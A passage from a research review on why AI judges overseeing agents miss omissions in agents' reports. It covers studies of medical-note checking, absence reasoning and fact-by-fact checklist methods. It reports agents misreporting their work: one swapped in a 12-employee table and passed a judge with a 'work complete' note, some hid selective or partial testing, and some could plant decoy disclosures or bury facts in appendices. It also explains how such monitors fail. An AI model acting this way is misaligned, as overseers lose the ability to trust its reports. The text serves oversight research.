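Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since a judge can list weak contrary evidence and then discount it. Xu didn't complete a planned human check of the dataset's labels. Because the experiment didn't vary emphasis, it can't show that emphasis caused any of these rulings. But it does show that a verdict is a poor guide to what a judge has noticed. An overseer might learn about the dropped data files in the complaint-sorting example and approve the report anyway.

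A judge's stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to what influenced it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah asked models to choose the better of two answers and added a label to each giving the year it was written. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. None of its explanations mentioned the labels. To find out whether emphasis affects a critic, researchers therefore have to vary the emphasis and see whether the critic's judgments change.

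### Do critics ask about what the author points out?

The best-known evidence that critics follow an author's focus comes from *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang et al., 2024). The researchers collected 500 machine-learning papers that disclosed limitations. They used a model to extract the criticisms from each paper's AI and human reviews and match them to those limitations, counting only close matches. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the disclosed limitations 4.5 times as much as the human reviews did. Three other models also repeated the disclosed limitations more than human reviewers did.

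In one example, the authors admitted that they had relied on one main benchmark, not tested larger models, mostly used fixed settings, and could not fully explain why their method worked. The AI review listed the same four points as weaknesses. Ye and colleagues warned that authors could exploit this by disclosing problems that are easy to fix. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) notes that authors sometimes admit minor weaknesses while avoiding deeper ones. An agent could do the same by admitting, for example, that it had tested only complaints written in English.

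But the 4.5-fold difference doesn't show that disclosure caused the overlap, because the researchers didn't remove the limitations and have the models review the papers again. The models might have raised the same points anyway. Human reviewers may also see little reason to repeat what authors have already admitted. And the comparison doesn't show whether the AI reviewers overlooked anything more serious as a result.

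The closest later evidence is a single case from Yang, Sha and colleagues. Their system rewrote a paper to openly admit some limitations as decoys. Three of the reviewer's six original criticisms disappeared, the other three became milder, and the two new ones matched the decoys. The score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10. We'd expect this if emphasis steered criticism away from real weaknesses. But the researchers chose the paper as an illustration, and the rewrite also changed several other things.

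Critics also have habits that may be unrelated to emphasis. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers often complained about weak comparisons with existing methods, while human reviewers often raised computing costs. In *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025), AI reviewers neglected novelty when listing papers' weaknesses. A critic that asks similar questions about every paper will miss some gaps regardless of what the author stresses.

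Brown and colleagues describe a case in which an assertion changed what a judge looked into. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 employees and analysed those. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying the work was complete, the judge saw the real tables listed but never looked inside them. It used its tools 11 times instead of 30 and gave a score of 95.

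In most of their wrong reversals, though, the Claude judges investigated much as before and then deferred to the note, which suggests that a misleading assertion changed their verdicts more than their questions. This is some evidence against the idea that emphasis steers questions, at least for stronger judges with a full record and tools. A critic that has only the agent's report may depend much more on what the agent emphasizes in it.

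### An experiment that would test this directly

None of these studies varies emphasis and omission separately in the same output and then scores the critic's questions. Doing this would take four versions of each report. For the complaint-sorting agent, they could be:

| | Dropped files not mentioned | Dropped files disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain stated once, in the results** | Plain report with a gap | Plain report without the gap |
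| **Gain in the title, a chart and the last line** | Emphatic report with a gap | Emphatic report without the gap |

The versions on the right would include a plain sentence saying that the agent dropped two data files before the second measurement. The versions on the left would have a neutral sentence of the same length instead. All four would give the same accuracy figures.

The critic would see one version and ask only three questions, because with no limit it could ask about both the gain and the data. Scorers who didn't know the purpose of the experiment would count a question as finding the gap if an honest answer would reveal the dropped files. For example, "Did both measurements use the same complaints?" would count, but "How large was the gain for each topic?" would not.

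The versions that disclose the files measure false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts made 260 comments on the weaknesses of AI-written reviews, and 37 of these were about the AI calling something missing when the paper contained it. A critic that often asks about dropped data even when the report discloses it isn't responding to the omission.

The table below uses invented figures to show what different results would mean. Each percentage is the share of reports where the critic asks whether the agent left out any data.

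| Plain, with gap | Emphatic, with gap | Plain, disclosed | Emphatic, disclosed | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Emphasis draws questions away from the gap |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | Emphasis does not affect whether the critic finds the gap |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | Emphasis makes the critic ask less about data in general, whether or not anything is missing |
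| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | The critic misses the gap anyway, so the test shows nothing about emphasis |

The first result would confirm the claim, provided that the critic also asked about the gain more often. The second would refute it for this kind of report, even if the critic scored the emphatic version higher, because the emphasis would have changed only the verdict. With about 80 different reports in each version, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%.

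The complaint-sorting example is an imperfect test because the 86% figure is a half-truth, so stressing it might lead the critic to the dropped files. The researchers should also test a pure omission, such as the unreported security hole. Emphasis could plausibly make half-truths easier for critics to find and pure omissions harder, in which case an experiment that averaged the two might show no effect.

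## Why is a gap harder to find than a mistake?

AI judges missed facts removed from medical notes even though nobody had written those notes to distract them. So something besides emphasis makes gaps hard to find.

Researchers have offered three main explanations, each suggesting a different remedy. If the cause is how language models read text, fixing it may take a different kind of model. If a gap takes more searching to find, critics need help knowing where to look. If critics overlook what they haven't been shown, as people often do, a reminder might be enough.

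### Is there nothing for the model to attend to?

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text through a mechanism called *attention*. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one with lists of numbers. One list, the *query*, encodes what kind of information would help at the current point in the text. Each available token also has a *key*, which encodes what kind of information it offers, and a *value*, which carries the information itself. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes:

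weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, d is the length of these lists, and the sum runs over all available tokens. The weights always add up to 1, so they must go to tokens that exist, even if those tokens match the query poorly.

Fu and colleagues proposed that models did badly on AbsenceBench because a deleted line, unlike a wrong word, leaves no key for the model's attention to match. To test this, they marked each deletion in the shortened texts with either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets.

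| Model | Average F1, no marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The markers clearly helped, but this is weak evidence about attention because a marker also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier for a person too. "Missing line" worked better than underscores for all three models, although both give the model something to attend to, so the marker's meaning probably helped as well. If the lack of a token were the whole problem, GPT-4.1-mini should have scored much higher than 52.1% with markers. Fu and colleagues call their account an initial hypothesis, and they did not calculate error bars.

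Later results from Claude 4 Sonnet, also a transformer, are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. *Croissant Tasks* reports that it nearly solved the poems and number sequences, and that it scored low on pull requests because it listed too many lines, not because it overlooked deletions. In one version of the pull request test, it found 92.6% of the deleted lines but listed an average of 26 lines per case, when fewer than four were missing. In the other, it found 99.9% and listed an average of 13. The longer lists alone don't explain the 99.9%, since picking 13 of the changed lines at random would have found only about a third of the deleted ones.

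These results come from an automated reproduction whose first full run scored much lower overall, at 59% and 71%. Splitting the work into batches and rerunning the faulty ones raised those scores to 92% and 96%. This makes the exact figures hard to interpret, but it also suggests that how someone organises the work can matter a great deal, even with the same architecture.

Reasoning may let models find a gap without having to detect an absence directly. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning models often wrote several times as much text as the original document contained, perhaps because they were rebuilding it to compare the two versions. A model that writes out the line it expects next can compare it with the line that is there.

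Markers don't help an overseer, however, because, as Fox and colleagues point out, an overseer who knew where to put one would already have found the gap. In the complaint-sorting example, only someone who already knew about the two dropped files could mark where the agent should have mentioned them. The missing sentence also has no single place in the report, since the agent could have put it in the methods, the results or a footnote.

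### How much searching does a gap require?

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to any reviewer, human or machine. Suppose an author has written a list that should contain every correct answer to some question. Give the reviewer a perfect test, so that whenever it names a candidate, it learns for certain whether that candidate belongs on the list. The reviewer doesn't know how many correct answers there are, and it can't test every candidate that the author left out. The argument then runs as follows:

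1. Any wrong entry is on the list. The reviewer can find all the wrong entries by testing each item in turn.
2. Any missing entry is somewhere among the candidates that are not on the list. The reviewer has to think of it before testing it.
3. Now compare two situations. In one, the list is complete. In the other, it lacks a single correct answer, which the reviewer never thinks of. Every test the reviewer runs gives the same result in both.
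4. The reviewer therefore can't certify that nothing is missing. To show that something is missing, it has to produce the missing answer, which is the very job the author failed to do.

Suppose a list has 20 entries and there are 1,000 other candidates, exactly one of which belongs on it. A reviewer that tests 50 of those candidates at random has a 5% chance of finding the missing one. It would need to test 950 for a 95% chance. Finding a wrong entry on the list would take at most 20 tests.

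An unsuccessful search also reveals very little. If the reviewer began by thinking there was a 50% chance that one answer was missing, then after 50 fruitless tests the chance would be:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

Good reviewers use their knowledge of the subject to narrow the search. If this reviewer could cut the 1,000 candidates to 100 that included the missing answer, 50 tests would find it half the time. Dropping awkward data is a familiar way to raise an accuracy figure, so an experienced overseer might ask about it early on. An unreported security hole on the company's server is much harder to guess.

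Chen and colleagues show that nobody can certify that nothing was left out under these conditions, but they do not claim that nobody can notice an omission. Reviewers in their answer-key experiment did find some of the missing words.

A count can also reveal a gap before anyone knows what is missing. If the agent had reported using 1,000 complaints in the first test and 900 in the second, the overseer would have known that 100 were missing. It would still have had to find out which ones and why.

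If reviewers only strike out wrong entries, repeated review can make a list more accurate but not more complete. The same would be true of an agent's report if its critics objected only to false statements. The report could even become less complete, because an agent can answer an objection by deleting the disputed sentence.

#### Does this explain the experiments?

The difficulty of search only partly explains why a gap is harder to find than a mistake. Evidence for this explanation is that models can know what belongs in a set and still fail to list it. Chen and colleagues asked three models to pick out every word in a list that fitted a simple rule, and the models had F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.48. When the models instead wrote the rule as a short program, which a computer then ran on the list, the scores were at least 0.98. The models therefore understood the rules but had difficulty producing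 the full set of words.

Repeated attempts didn't solve this. In another test, the researchers had each model attempt a list ten times and pooled its answers, but the pool never contained more than 55% of the correct entries. When each model then filtered its own pool, the final list was no better overall than a single attempt. An overseer that asks the same critic the same open question many times may run into a similar limit.

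But the size of the search can't explain the results on medical notes. Every omitted fact was in the transcript, so the judges could have checked the note against it fact by fact. GPT-5.1 had only 15 words to check for each rule-based answer key, and it still did poorly on missing ones. In both experiments the models answered without reasoning, which left them little room to search step by step. The search was still possible in these experiments, but it may not be for an overseer who has only the agent's report.

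Even after a critic has named a possible gap, someone has to decide whether it matters. In the study by Fox and colleagues, models proposed faults in medical notes and a panel checked them. The panel upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and 24.6% of the alleged fabrications, but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. A panel can check a dose against the transcript, but it has to judge whether a note should have included a particular fact. The rate for omissions may also be low because the models proposed many trivial ones.

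### Do people overlook gaps in the same way?

*Omission neglect* is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge from the information at hand without allowing for what is missing. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Some saw a version without several major causes. They assigned more breakdowns to "all other problems", but far too few to account for the missing causes. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

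A related finding about learning is called the *feature-positive effect*. Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported in 1980 that students worked out a rule more easily when the presence of a symbol marked the correct patterns than when its absence did. The students could see every pattern, but they were slower to treat an absence as a clue.

*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, a paper on how people respond to persuasive messages, cites evidence that a reminder can correct people's failure to notice omissions, but notes that someone has to give the reminder.

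Fox and colleagues tried something similar on an AI judge whose instructions originally included the line "omissions are NOT errors". They compared three versions of the instructions:

| Instructions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.4% | 12.1% | 0.518 |
| Line about omissions deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% | 0.505 |
| Line replaced by an instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 0.556 |

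Compared with deleting the line, the reminder nearly doubled detection without raising false alarms, which was unusual among the changes the researchers tried. But the judge still missed three-quarters of the omissions, so its failures can't have come only from not being told to look.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation and an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. In some cases the reasoning was sound, and in others the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. The participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

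| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step removed | 39.4% |
| Contradiction introduced | 69.0% |
| Detail invented | 66.3% |

AI models that did the same task also detected omissions much less reliably than the other faults. This seems to conflict with the study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught omissions and factual errors about equally often. One possible reason is that Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained a "factual or logical error", so someone could notice a missing step and still answer no. Another is that the physicians didn't have the source documents, which may have made factual errors harder to catch. It is unclear whether people generally find omissions harder to detect than errors.

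If people have the same difficulty, the attention hypothesis can't be the full explanation, because it relies on a feature of transformers. Fu and colleagues believe models fail for quite different reasons than people do, because the same models are extremely good at finding an odd sentence inserted into a long text. They may be right, since two kinds of reader can miss the same gap for different reasons. The psychological studies are a good source of remedies to try on models, but they don't show why models fail.

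People absorbed in one task can miss something in plain view. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, which is easy to confuse with omission neglect but is a separate failing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies this idea to AI and distinguishes it from the problem that AbsenceBench tests, because in the inattentional case the information is present and the model could report it under other instructions. An overseer with the agent's log could fail in this way too. The log might plainly record that the agent dropped two files, but an overseer checking the accuracy figures might not mention it.

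### When does silence mean "no"?

An overseer that notices a report doesn't mention something still has to work out why. If the complaint-sorting report doesn't mention dropped data, the agent may have dropped none, or it may have dropped some without reporting it.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built a test of this judgment called CROWN-QA. In every case, the model sees a record that doesn't mention the thing in question. It has to answer either "no" or "unknown". "No" is correct only if two conditions hold:

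- the record is complete for whatever it covers;
- what it covers includes everything the question asks about.

In one example, the model must say whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. It sees three other titles. The correct answer is "no" if they come from the "master index" of the proceedings, but "unknown" if they come from the "highlights digest", because a digest leaves papers out.

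The main test has 2,500 such pairs, in which the question and the listed facts stay the same and only the description of the record changes. The second record is partial in half the pairs, and in the rest it is complete but covers too little, such as an index of one section of the conference when the question is about all of them. A model that always answers "no" or always answers "unknown" gets one item in every pair right, so Min and colleagues also counted how often models got both right.

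| Model | Instructions | Answered "no" when the answer was "unknown" | Answered "unknown" when the answer was "no" | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Basic | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule explained, with reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Basic | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule explained, with reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
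| Gemma-4-12B | Basic | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule explained, with reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

With basic instructions, all three models were more likely to treat silence as a "no" when they shouldn't than to be too cautious. Explaining the rule and letting them reason helped a good deal, but mainly when the text stated outright whether the record was complete or partial. With that help, the models got 95% to 100% of those pairs right. When they had to infer completeness from a name such as "master index" or "highlights digest", they got only 6% to 15% of pairs right, usually answering "no" to both cases in a pair.

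Some of these labels are debatable. Saying that a master index "lists these titles" doesn't rule out other titles, so a very cautious reader might answer "unknown" both times. This doesn't explain the models' errors, which went in the opposite direction. The more important limits are that Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, which today's best would probably beat, and did not test people for comparison.

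Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" whenever it was uncertain cut unjustified "no" answers from 26.9% to 13.0%, but raised unjustified "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 30.6%. The researchers also had models write down what the question covered and what the record covered before deciding. When a decision was wrong, the first mistake was most often in judging how much the record covered, rather than in drawing a conclusion from a correct description.

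The pattern also appeared with real documents. The researchers asked models questions that each covered two collections of conference proceedings, and showed them either one complete collection or a selection of titles from both. The correct answer was always "unknown". With the rule explained and room to reason, the models answered "unknown" in 94% to 100% of cases when they saw one complete collection. When they saw a selection from both, Qwen did so in 66.5% of cases, Claude Haiku in 27.8% and Gemma in 3.4%.

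An agent's report is almost always a summary that leaves out most of the agent's actions, so an action's absence from the report is little evidence that it didn't happen. A log can be complete, but only for the kinds of action it records. If it lists every file the agent opened with its file-reading tool, it can show that the agent never opened a certain file with that tool. But if the agent could also run a program of its own, it might have read the file that way.

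CROWN-QA allows only two answers, while in practice silence can be stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent dropped some data. If agents that drop data report it 95% of the time, a report that doesn't mention it lowers the chance to about 1%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1%

If an overseer starts with a 20% chance that an agent ran into a problem, and agents like this one report such problems only 10% of the time, the agent's silence lowers that chance to just 18%. The overseer therefore needs to know how often these agents disclose problems, which may depend on whether they gain by keeping quiet.

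## Does it help to list what should be there and check each item?

An overseer that has the agent's log can list the important facts in it and look for each one in the report, so it doesn't have to guess what it means when the report doesn't mention something. This replaces one open question, "is anything missing?", with many specific checks, such as "does the report state that the agent dropped two files?"

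Fox and colleagues built a procedure like this for medical notes, using the transcript of the consultation as the source:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the important facts, with the words that support each one. It never sees the note, because a list drawn up with the note in view could inherit the note's gaps.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A fact is critical if leaving it out could change what the next clinician does or create a safety risk.
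3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, which might affect how hard it looks. Any fact marked absent gets a second look, and only an exact quotation from the note can overturn the verdict.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A typical transcript produced about 38 facts. For the complaint-sorting agent, the log would take the transcript's place. Suppose the agent had also noticed the security hole on the company's server. Part of the list might look like this:

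| Fact in the log | Grade | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The new model sorted 86% of the complaints in the second test correctly | Critical | Yes |
| The agent removed two files, holding 100 complaints, before the second test | Critical | No |
| The agent found a security hole on the server | Critical | No |
| The agent restarted a program that had run out of memory | Peripheral | No |

The second and third rows would each trigger a flag. In the log, the security hole is as easy to find as anything else.

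### Simpler remedies

Fox and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the judge. Asking about completeness as well as accuracy, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, and combining eight answers each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. None of these changes made the judge usable, which they defined as flagging incomplete notes clearly more often than complete ones while flagging at most 10% of the complete ones. The reminder to report omissions also failed this test, because the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

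In code review, too, asking more often raises false alarms along with detection. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model read each program up to eight times and counted a program as flagged if any reading reported a serious fault. The share of faulty programs flagged rose from 10.7% after one reading to 30.0% after eight, but after eight readings the model had also flagged 16.0% of the programs that passed every test.

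Fox and colleagues then used a program called GEPA to search for better instructions. GEPA has a model study the judge's mistakes and rewrite the prompt, then keeps the rewrite if it scores better. In one search, the judge found 12 of 48 omissions with the winning prompt and 1 with the original, in the notes used to select the winner. On notes the search had never used, with each prompt run eight times, the judge found 11 of 131 omissions with the winning prompt and 17 with the original. The selection notes came from only 20 consultations, too few to separate a real improvement from luck.

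The winning prompt from an earlier search told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, an idea that none of the starting prompts contained. It did badly at first, flagging 23.0% of incomplete notes and 21.9% of complete ones. The judge had to answer without reasoning, so it couldn't write out the list first. With reasoning switched on, the same prompt was one of the two methods that worked.

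### Is it the list or the separate checks?

Fox and colleagues compared several versions of the procedure to find out which part helps, using 131 pairs of notes they had kept out of the prompt searches.

| What the judge did | Paired discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|
| Gave the whole note one score | 0.570 |
| The same, with a list of facts to look for | 0.634 |
| The same, with reasoning but no list | 0.670 |
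| The same, with both | 0.699 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 0.786 |

Having the list accounts for about 30% of the difference between the first row and the last:

(0.634 − 0.570) / (0.786 − 0.570) ≈ 0.30

That share is uncertain because the researchers ran the second version only once, and the first version's score varied between 0.508 and 0.603 across runs. The advantage of separate verdicts is more certain, since three runs scored between 0.771 and 0.801, well above the 0.699 the judge reached with both the list and reasoning.

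One reason may be that a single score discards most of what the judge finds. Even when given the list, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes, and many faulty notes were therefore bound to get the same score as sound ones.

Breaking the task into parts works better when the parts are specific. On the full benchmark, a judge that scored several general qualities separately reached only 0.568 on omissions. A judge using a checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript reached 0.647, and one using a list of about 62 facts reached 0.817.

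All of these results may unfairly favor methods that list facts from transcripts, because the researchers built the benchmark by listing facts in the same way and removing one. They reply that the 62-fact version had its own prompts and used a different model to list the facts, yet scored 0.801 on the same held-out pairs. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the closed-check method and the best basic judge disagreed, without revealing which method had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the closed checks on all ten. However, the physician was one of the authors, who designed the method and sell evaluation software, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

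### Why one missing fact should be enough for a flag

Averaging a judge's verdicts on each fact can rank a dangerous note above a safe one. If a note should contain 38 facts and omits only the patient's drug allergy, it scores 37/38, or 97%. A complete note in which the judge overlooks two trivial details scores 36/38, or 95%.

In the experiment, complete notes averaged 95.3% and incomplete ones 92.9%, which left little room for a threshold between them. A threshold on the average that flagged 2.1% of complete notes caught 7.6% of incomplete ones. Flagging any note with a critical fact judged absent caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

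How well the rule works depends on how the facts are graded. When the researchers extended it to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes often leave such facts out. People can also disagree about which facts are critical. The physician regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags. All ten mattered clinically, but the physician at first called only one critical, then six after considering more of the context.

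### How much would the flags be worth?

The two working methods have different strengths:

| | Closed checks with the rule | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 out of 10 |
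| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for one run |

The single prompt's detection figures come from a majority vote over three runs. Most of the cost of the closed checks comes from grading the facts. The cost falls to $0.14 when several notes share a transcript, but an agent usually writes one report per task, so the higher price is the relevant one. A long log would cost more to check.

How much to trust a flag depends on how common omissions are. Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 reports, 100 of which have an omission, and the rates from the medical notes apply. The closed checks would correctly flag 100 × 0.246 ≈ 25 reports and wrongly flag 900 × 0.027 ≈ 24. The table also includes the single prompt and the best basic judge.

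| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best basic judge | 8 | 59 | 12% | 92 |
| Closed checks with the rule | 25 | 24 | 50% | 75 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 37 | 56 | 40% | 63 |

Half the flags are correct, a large improvement on one in eight, and someone could reasonably look into 49 flags. But a report that passes is only slightly less likely to have an omission. Of the reports that the closed checks don't flag, 7.9% still have one, compared with 10% of all reports. With the single prompt, 7.0% of unflagged reports have one.

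About 90% of the flags from the closed checks would be correct if half of the reports had omissions, but only about 8% would be if one in a hundred did. The false-alarm rates are also rough, because they are based on 3 and 7 flags among 112 complete notes. The 95% interval for the closed checks runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, which would mean 8 to 68 false flags in the example.

The closed checks have a smaller advantage with a better judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, they caught 22.1% of the held-out omissions, while a plain request for one score caught 16.5%, both with 2.1% false alarms. It is also unclear how much the instruction to list facts helps the single prompt. A plain prompt with the same amount of reasoning had almost the same paired discrimination, 0.670 compared with 0.669 for the single prompt. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt could also produce usable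 flags.

### Invented facts, repeated facts and real notes

Closed checks are poor at finding errors of commission. A list made from the transcript can't contain something the note invented, so none of the checks cover it. The closed-check method reached 0.661 on these errors, while the best basic judge reached 0.939. On ten notes with an invented addition, the closed-check method usually gave the faulty note the better score. The single prompt, which also told the judge to check the note's statements against the transcript, reached 0.978. An overseer using closed checks would therefore need a separate check for accuracy.

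Both methods also failed when a fact appeared twice and the researchers removed only the main statement. The closed checks flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged 4. It's arguable whether they should have flagged any, since the information was still there. But in 55 of the collection's 61 such notes, the remaining statement was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look.

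An agent could exploit this, deliberately or not. If the complaint-sorting report mentioned the dropped files only in an appendix about software problems, it would pass the check "does the report state that the agent dropped two files?" The 86% in the title would mislead just as many readers. A better check would be whether the report mentions the dropped files wherever it gives the accuracy figure. Fox and colleagues suggest something similar, checking each section of a note separately, but they haven't tested it.

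The error rates changed sharply on the 261 notes from commercial products. Closed checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which a panel of models found no fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more than the repaired ones did, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. With its threshold lowered to flag only scores below 8, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those without a fault found. However, the researchers chose that threshold using the same notes, and they didn't adjust the closed-check rule.

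The content of the flags was more reliable. The closed checks flagged 45 notes that had a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them, at least one of the facts the checks named appeared to match an omission the panel had confirmed. The researchers matched them by comparing words, so the figure is rough. Anyone using these methods on agents would have to measure false alarms on those agents' own reports, but might still get useful leads to investigate.

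### Making the list from an agent's log

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much an overseer gains from seeing an agent's log, using two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. In one run, the researchers scrambled 30% of the labels in the test data, so an honest result should have been about 70% at most. The system reported 71%. Its code showed that it had tested on only part of the data, but the paper it wrote didn't mention this.

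The researchers then asked a model to look for four faults in these systems' papers, using 200 examples for each fault, half of them sound. The model was always told what to look for, and it saw either the paper alone or the paper with the log and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, log and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects flagged, all four faults | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged, all four faults | 44.3% | 30.0% |
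| Faulty projects flagged, selective reporting only | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Sound projects flagged, selective reporting only | 25.0% | 27.0% |

Selective reporting, in which the system tries several methods and reports only the best result, is the closest of the four faults to an omission. Giving the model the log more than doubled detection and hardly changed false alarms. Even so, if one project in ten had this fault, the model would raise 67 correct flags and 243 false ones per 1,000 projects. The experiment supports giving the overseer the log, but it doesn't test closed checks, because the model gave one verdict per fault without first listing the facts in the log.

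Closed checks may be harder to use on a long log, because each additional fact to check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a fact absent 0.3% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would flag about 3% of complete reports if there were 10 critical facts, and about 26% if there were 100.

A log also shows much more about what the agent did than about what it should have done. If the complaint-sorting agent never tried its model on new complaints, the log may have no entry to extract, so the overseer has to base the list on the task itself. Before reading the report, for example, the overseer could decide that the report must state how many complaints each test used, whether the tests used the same complaints, and what the agent excluded.

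Dong tested a list of this kind on tables of scientific data. He wrote a program based on each dataset's documentation, which gave the meaning and unit of every column, and finalized its checks before creating any test cases. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and none of the 140 sound ones. A model that read the same tables flagged 65 faulty and 4 sound ones, and together they caught 112 of the faulty tables. The program was better at catching faults that could be anticipated from the documentation, such as duplicated rows, while the model caught some mixed-up units and swapped columns that the program missed. These were errors in data rather than omissions from reports, but a list written in advance would probably also miss problems its writer didn't anticipate, so it would cover the dropped complaints but not the security hole.

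An overseer with no log can list what should be there, but it has nothing to check the list against. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the model that saw only the paper did no better than chance, even though it had a description of each fault to look for.

### What if the record is wrong or incomplete?

A log is less useful if the agent can write to it. Dong created 74 faulty scientific results, each consisting of a program, a log, a results file and a report. In 49 of them, some of these parts disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. Automatic checks traced every reported number to its source, and they flagged all 49 inconsistent results but none of the 25 consistent ones.

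A model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also flagged 12 of 74 results that were meant to be sound, but 8 of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. The calculations were small enough for the model to do by hand, which won't be true of most agents' work. It would be safer to take the list from a record that the agent can't edit.

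Gaps in a record cause a different problem. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. LLM judges had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and could often infer from these that one had replaced the other. Some judges also saw an entry from a record of replacements.

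With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
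|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. With the "in force" version, they missed 77 cases and raised no objection of any kind in 75 of them. Changing the entry to the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't recover the catches they had lost. This resembles models' tendency to treat silence as a "no", except that here they also had evidence to the contrary.

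When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the problems it had stopped catching, but the warning also brought back false alarms. On 48 answers citing a standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 raised 8 false alarms without the record, none with the incomplete record and 8 with the warning. Gemini raised 6, none and 6. The record was right about all 48 standards, so the judges seem to have switched from relying on it to ignoring it, without weighing it against the documents.

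Shah and colleagues also let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, and no other judge did so more than 3 times. The experiment covered only one collection of documents and one type of error. Deleting a second random set of entries produced the same drop for all four judges, though half of those entries were also in the first set.

An overseer working from a list of facts could have the same difficulty. If the log doesn't show that the agent dropped two files, the list won't mention them, and a judge using the list may stop looking for other signs, such as a change in the number of complaints. One precaution would be to have one judge read the report without the list and another work through the list, then investigate any problem either one raises. None of these studies tested this, and it would mean accepting the false alarms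 of both judges.

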